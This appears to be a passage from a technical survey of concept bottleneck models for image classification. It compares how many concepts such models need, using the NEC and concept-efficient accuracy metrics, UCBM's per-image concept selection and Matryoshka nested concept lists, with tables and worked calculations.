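On ImageNet, pruning is harmless down to 2,000 concepts, where it beats retraining by 1.37 points. One likely reason is that MM-CBM adds up only the five largest products, which seldom involve a low-ranked concept. When pruning does remove a concept that would have been in the top five, the remaining 2,000 probably include a substitute. At 500 concepts, retraining is again better, by 5.40 points.

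### Classes, dimensions and labels

The number of classes greatly affects accuracy with the shortest concept lists. The table below shows the share of long-list accuracy that Yan and colleagues' models retain with four concepts selected using the class labels.

| Dataset | Classes | Share retained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64% |
| Oxford Pets | 37 | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 21% |
| Food-101 | 101 | 20% |
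| Flower-102 | 102 | 32% |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 18% |
| CUB | 200 | 19% |
| ImageNet animals | 397 | 12% |

The share falls as the number of classes grows, with Flower-102 as the main exception. Class similarity seems to matter less in these figures. CUB's 200 bird species look far more alike than the classes of CIFAR-100, yet the two datasets retain almost the same share.

Similarity between classes matters more when concepts are chosen without labels. With 32 concepts, a random subset is nearly as accurate as the learned one on CIFAR-100 but much less accurate on CUB, where the classes are more similar. Similar classes may therefore need better-chosen concepts than dissimilar ones, but not more of them.

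The embedding dimension limits how much a longer list can add, as the rank argument implies. In LaBo, seven of the 11 datasets already have more concepts than the 768 embedding dimensions at ten concepts per class. Increasing from ten to 50 per class adds only 1.05 points of accuracy with all the training images, but 5.03 points with one image per class. The extra descriptions help more in the one-image case because there are too few labels to learn good weights without them.

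Much larger vocabularies are necessarily redundant for the same reason. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) tests vocabularies of 15,000 and 18,490 concepts, among others. It uses singular value decomposition to estimate redundancy and reports that a vocabulary can shrink substantially with little loss of accuracy.

The candidate pool is another source of variation. MM-CBM generated a vocabulary for CIFAR-100 five times with the same prompts. Even with near-synonyms counted as matches, the overlap between two vocabularies averaged only 0.48 of their combined size. An accuracy curve from one run can therefore depend on which descriptions the language model happened to write.

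### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues object to comparing models by total list length. A short shared list may omit concepts that some classes need, and if the final layer is dense, every prediction still depends on the whole list. Their alternative is the number of effective concepts, or NEC:

NEC = (number of nonzero weights in the final layer) / (number of classes).

If half the species in a model have two nonzero weights each and the other half have eight, the NEC is 5. ANEC-5 is the accuracy at NEC = 5, and ANEC-avg is the average accuracy over several NEC values. After their theorem on random concepts, Srivastava and colleagues wanted a setting in which meaningful concepts could visibly outperform random ones.

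Limiting LaBo to five selected concepts per class lowers its accuracy by less than two points on average, but limiting it to five nonzero weights per class lowers it far more. The table compares ANEC-5 results from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* with accuracies that Zhao and colleagues measured without a limit of five. Both use the small CLIP encoder RN50, but the runs are separate, so differences of a point or two mean little.

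| Method | Setting | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | No limit of five | 87.5% | 68.1% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| LaBo | NEC = 5 | 78.7% | 44.8% | 42.0% | 24.3% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | No limit of five | 87.3% | 68.8% | 58.6% | 67.5% |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | NEC = 5 | 84.1% | 56.5% | 31.4% | 52.9% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | No limit of five | 89.6% | 68.3% | 68.0% | 65.7% |
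| Srivastava and colleagues | NEC = 5 | 88.6% | 65.7% | 60.4% | 59.7% |

On ImageNet, limiting the number of concepts lowers LaBo's accuracy by 47.8 points and that of Srivastava and colleagues' method by 6.0. LaBo's softmax spreads each class's weight over the whole concept list, so the limit removes most of the concepts the layer learned to use. LaBo's drop is therefore only weak evidence about the quality of its concepts.

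Srivastava and colleagues report outperforming earlier methods by 4.27 to 51.09 points at NEC = 5 and by 0.45 to 29.78 points on ANEC-avg. ANEC-avg also includes larger budgets, so its smaller margins suggest that the lead narrows as the models use more concepts.

For its results at "NEC = 5", MM-CBM picks the five largest products afresh for every pair of image and class, so one class can rely on different concepts in different photographs. The method of Srivastava and colleagues instead fixes a small set of concepts for each class during training. MM-CBM's rule is less restrictive, which may account for part of its 10.75-point lead on ImageNet (70.49% against 59.74%). On the other three datasets, MM-CBM averages 71.3% and the method of Srivastava and colleagues averages 71.6%.

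*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the measure to compare hyperbolic and Euclidean embedding spaces. Hyperbolic space has more room for hierarchies, so it may suit concepts that range from general to specific. On SUN397, a dataset of 397 kinds of scene, the hyperbolic model reaches 65.7% accuracy with 20 effective concepts. A Euclidean baseline scores nearly seven points lower and needs about 70 effective concepts to match it.

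Even at a fixed NEC, accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. The hyperbolic model reaches 34.6% on ImageNet with ten effective concepts, more than double its own baseline, but Srivastava and colleagues reach 59.7% with five, using a different encoder.

### Concept-efficient accuracy

Zhao and colleagues object that NEC requires changes to training and further tuning. They propose a score that anyone can calculate from a finished model's accuracy and its number of concepts *m*. For *N* classes, concept-efficient accuracy (CEA) is

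CEA = accuracy / (log<sub>*k*</sub> *m*)<sup>β</sup>, with *k* = ⌈log<sub>2</sub> *N*⌉ and β = 0.25.

*k* is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that can give every class a different pattern of answers. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, *k* is 10, because nine concepts give only 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 patterns and ten give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. A model with exactly *k* concepts has a CEA equal to its accuracy, and using more concepts lowers the score.

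LaBo's ImageNet model has 50,000 concepts and reaches 72.1% accuracy with RN50. The base-10 logarithm of 50,000 is 4.699, and 4.699<sup>0.25</sup> is 1.472, so the CEA is 72.1 / 1.472 = 49.0. The table shows what would happen with fewer concepts.

| Concepts | CEA if accuracy stays at 72.1% | Accuracy that would keep CEA at 49.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 49.0 | 72.1% |
| 5,000 | 52.0 | 67.9% |
| 500 | 56.3 | 62.8% |
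| 50 | 63.2 | 55.9% |
| 10 | 72.1 | 49.0% |

Removing 45,000 concepts without losing accuracy would raise the score by only 3.0 points. If the removal lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, the score would not change. The penalty for longer lists is mild because the formula uses the fourth root of the logarithm of the list length.

The penalty is so mild that LaBo has a slightly higher CEA on ImageNet than the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, 49.0 against 48.8. The latter is 4.6 points less accurate but has only about 4,500 concepts, a count inferred from the CEA formula. The ranking depends on β, which has no theoretically determined value. At β = 0.3, their method would lead by 45.7 to 45.3, and at β = 1 by 18.4 to 15.3.

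The justification for *k* also applies only to binary concepts. PS-CBM trains its concept layer on yes-or-no labels, but its final layer receives real numbers, as in the other models. A single real-valued score can separate any number of classes. Number the classes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let class *y* have the total

*ys* − *y*²/2,

where *s* is the score. This is an ordinary linear layer with a weight of *y* and a constant of −*y*²/2 for each class. If *s* = 2.2, the first three classes have totals of 1.7, 2.4 and 2.1, so class 2 wins. In general, the class whose number is closest to *s* wins, so one concept would be enough if its score fell near a different number for each class.

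No real concept sorts 1,000 classes this neatly, and noise in the scores would make such a model useless. But the minimum of ten concepts applies only to binary answers, and models with real-valued scores can use fewer. Below the minimum, the logarithm is less than 1 and CEA exceeds accuracy. For CUB, *k* is 8, so Yan and colleagues' four-concept model has a CEA of 14.4 with an accuracy of 12.98%. The formula divides by zero at *m* = 1.

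The theoretical minimum of eight binary concepts isn't a realistic target for distinguishing all 200 bird species. Eight concepts allow 256 patterns, but each would have to split the species almost evenly and independently of the others. Eight learned descriptions with real-valued scores reached 31.67% accuracy.

### Concepts that affect one image

CEA counts concepts in the whole model, and NEC counts them per class. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the concepts that are active for a single image. A concept is active if its score is nonzero and its weight is nonzero for at least one class.

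By this count, individual predictions still use many concepts even when the weights are sparse. On ImageNet, Srivastava and colleagues' method at NEC = 5 averages 3,019 active concepts per image, and Oikarinen and colleagues' method averages 4,238. Each class has only a handful of nonzero weights, but the 1,000 classes use different concepts, and nearly every concept has a nonzero score on every image. The figures also imply that classes rarely share concepts, since about 5,000 nonzero weights over some 3,000 concepts works out to fewer than two classes per concept on average.

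Schrodi and colleagues' model, UCBM, sets most scores to zero before the final layer. Its concepts are not text. The method takes a trained image network and uses non-negative matrix factorisation to split its activations into recurring patterns, which people then interpret from the image crops that match them best. For each new image, the model works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the network's activations and every concept.
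2. Subtract a trained offset from each similarity, because some concepts score high on almost everything.
3. Keep the *k* largest results and set the rest to zero.
4. Classify with a sparse linear layer.

The pelican photograph from the start has scores of 0.29 for the wingtips, 0.18 for the red head and 0.27 for the bill. Subtracting invented offsets of 0.20, 0.17 and 0.22 leaves 0.09, 0.01 and 0.05. With *k* = 2, the classifier receives 0.09, 0 and 0.05, so the red head no longer affects any class.

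On ImageNet, UCBM uses 42 of its 3,000 concepts per image, or 1.4%. Without the selection step, all 3,000 are active. With trained on/off masks like those of Panousis and colleagues, an average of 1,996 are active. Schrodi and colleagues report that UCBM is also mostly more accurate than earlier concept bottlenecks.

UCBM chooses concepts using only their scores and a fixed offset for each concept, so its choice cannot add information about the class that the scores lack, as those masks can. But a concept that slips from 42nd to 43rd place drops from its full value to zero, even if its score hardly changed. The 42 concepts also differ between images, so someone who wants to understand the whole model still has to learn 3,000 concepts.

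### One model for several budgets

Someone who needs both a 16-concept model and a 64-concept model could train them separately. Pruning a single model takes less computation but can ruin its accuracy, as MM-CBM's fall to 10.10% on CUB shows. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to work with several numbers of concepts. It puts the concepts in a fixed order, and each shorter list is the beginning of the longest one, like nested Russian dolls. The concepts come from human annotations on CUB, LAD and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

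To order the concepts, Chen and colleagues use a rule called minimum redundancy maximum relevance. At each step, it adds the concept *c* with the highest value of

*I*(*c*; *Y*) − (average of *I*(*c*; *c*′) over the concepts *c*′ already chosen),

where *I* is mutual information and *Y* is the class. Suppose "long yellow bill" comes first, "huge yellow beak" carries 0.38 bits about the species and "black wingtips" 0.25. If the beak shares 0.30 bits with the bill and the wingtips share 0.05, the beak scores 0.08 and the wingtips 0.20, so the wingtips come second.

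Because the rule averages the overlap, it keeps redundant concepts out of short lists better than out of long ones. Suppose the list already holds ten concepts, including the bill, and both candidates share only 0.02 bits with each of the other nine. The beak's average overlap is then 0.05 bits. It scores 0.33 against 0.23 for the wingtips and enters the list, although it overlaps with the bill as much as before.

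The standard model has a separate linear classifier for each length, for example the first 8, 16 and 32 concepts. The training loss is the sum of the classifiers' losses plus a term that keeps the concept predictions close to the human annotations. A smaller version uses one set of weights for every length and ignores the concepts after the cutoff. With the three lengths above, it stores 32 weights per class instead of 56, and it can stop at any number of concepts. It is slightly less accurate, because the best weights for the first eight concepts alone may not be the best when 24 more are added. Stammer and colleagues use nested dropout for a similar purpose, but choose the length for each image based on the model's confidence.

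Chen and colleagues report that the nested model is about as accurate as separately trained ones, but training it this way creates pressure towards label encoding. Every classifier uses the first eight concepts, and the shortest uses only those eight, so the classification losses push their scores to carry as much information about the species as possible. Only the annotation loss keeps each score tied to the concept it is named after. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leakage and say that accuracy at small budgets stays strong when they train the concept layer separately from the classifiers.

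#### How many concepts a person must check

The main intended use is correction by an expert, who checks the concepts in order, fixes the wrong ones and stops when the prediction is right. This assumes the expert can recognise the right answer, which is realistic when reviewing known mistakes but less so when making a new diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues claim that the expected number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the list length *K*. Let each level of the list be *r* times as long as the one before, and let the probability of stopping at a level shrink by a factor γ each time. The expected number of checks is then roughly proportional to

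1 + *r*γ + (*r*γ)² + …,

with one term per level. If *r*γ is below 1, the sum stays bounded however long the list becomes. If *r*γ equals 1, every term is the same, and the sum grows with the number of levels, which is the logarithm of *K*. If *r*γ is above 1, the last terms dominate and the cost grows as a power of *K*.

On CUB, the fitted value of γ is 0.9636. If each level is twice as long as the last, as with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, *r*γ is 1.93 and the average number of concepts the expert checks grows as *K*<sup>0.95</sup>, almost as fast as the list itself. If each level added just one concept, the expert would check about 27 concepts on average, however long the list, but this would violate the theorem's assumption that levels grow by a constant factor.
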